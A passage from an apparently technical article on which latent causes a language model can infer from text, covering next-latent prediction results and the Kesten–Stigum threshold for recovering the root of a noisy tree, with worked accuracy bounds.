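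Models trained with next-latent prediction also solved nearly all the path problems in which the context included the graph. On short stories, linear probes on their activations predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better than probes on an ordinary model, and predicted the next word at least as well. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, however, the benchmark gains were small, and next-token prediction on the training corpus got slightly worse. None of these tests compares the activations with a known posterior, so they don't show how well a linear probe could recover one.

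### Causes that leave no usable trace

If two values of a latent give every possible text the same probability, then by Bayes' rule no text can change their relative odds. For example, whether an author typed or dictated a text may have no effect on the words. In that case, a longer window or a larger corpus cannot show which method the author used. Only information from outside the text, such as a record of how the author worked, could do so.

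A cause can also influence every word and still be impossible to recover. Suppose an author's attitude, favourable or hostile, shapes the chapters of a book, the chapters shape their sections, and so on down to the words. In the simplest model, the attitude is the root of a tree. Each node has b children, and each child has its parent's value, flipped with probability ε. The reader sees only the words, at the bottom level.

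Let θ = 1 − 2ε, which is the correlation between a parent and its child. As the tree gets deeper, a reader can still guess the root better than chance if and only if

b × θ² > 1

Probabilists call this the Kesten–Stigum threshold. With two children per node, flips must be rarer than about 14.6%.

The formula reflects two opposing effects. Each new level multiplies the number of words by b, but it reduces the information that one word holds about the root, multiplying it by about θ². After n levels, a single word holds at most θ^(2n) bits. In these trees, all the words together hold at most the sum of these amounts, (b × θ²)^n bits. Below the threshold, this bound goes to zero even though the text keeps getting longer. Above the threshold, counting the favourable and hostile words is enough to beat chance at any depth.

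For two children per node, the best possible accuracy is:

| Flip probability | b × θ² | 10 levels (1,024 words) | 20 levels (about a million words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | at most 61% | at most 52% |
| 10% | 1.28 | at least 72% | at least 72% |

More text doesn't help here because it comes from adding levels, and each level adds noise between the root and the words. If the author instead wrote more chapters, each an independent copy of the same attitude, the evidence would accumulate as it does for a fixed topic. Latents lower in the tree also remain partly recoverable. With 20% flips, a single word predicts its parent's value with 80% accuracy. The grammar of Cagnetta and Wyart has no such threshold, because a complete sentence in that grammar determines the whole tree.

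Below the threshold, a next-token predictor gains almost nothing by tracking the root. Knowing the root in advance would reduce the total loss over the text by exactly the information that the words hold about it. With 20% flips and 1,024 words, that is at most 0.037 bits.
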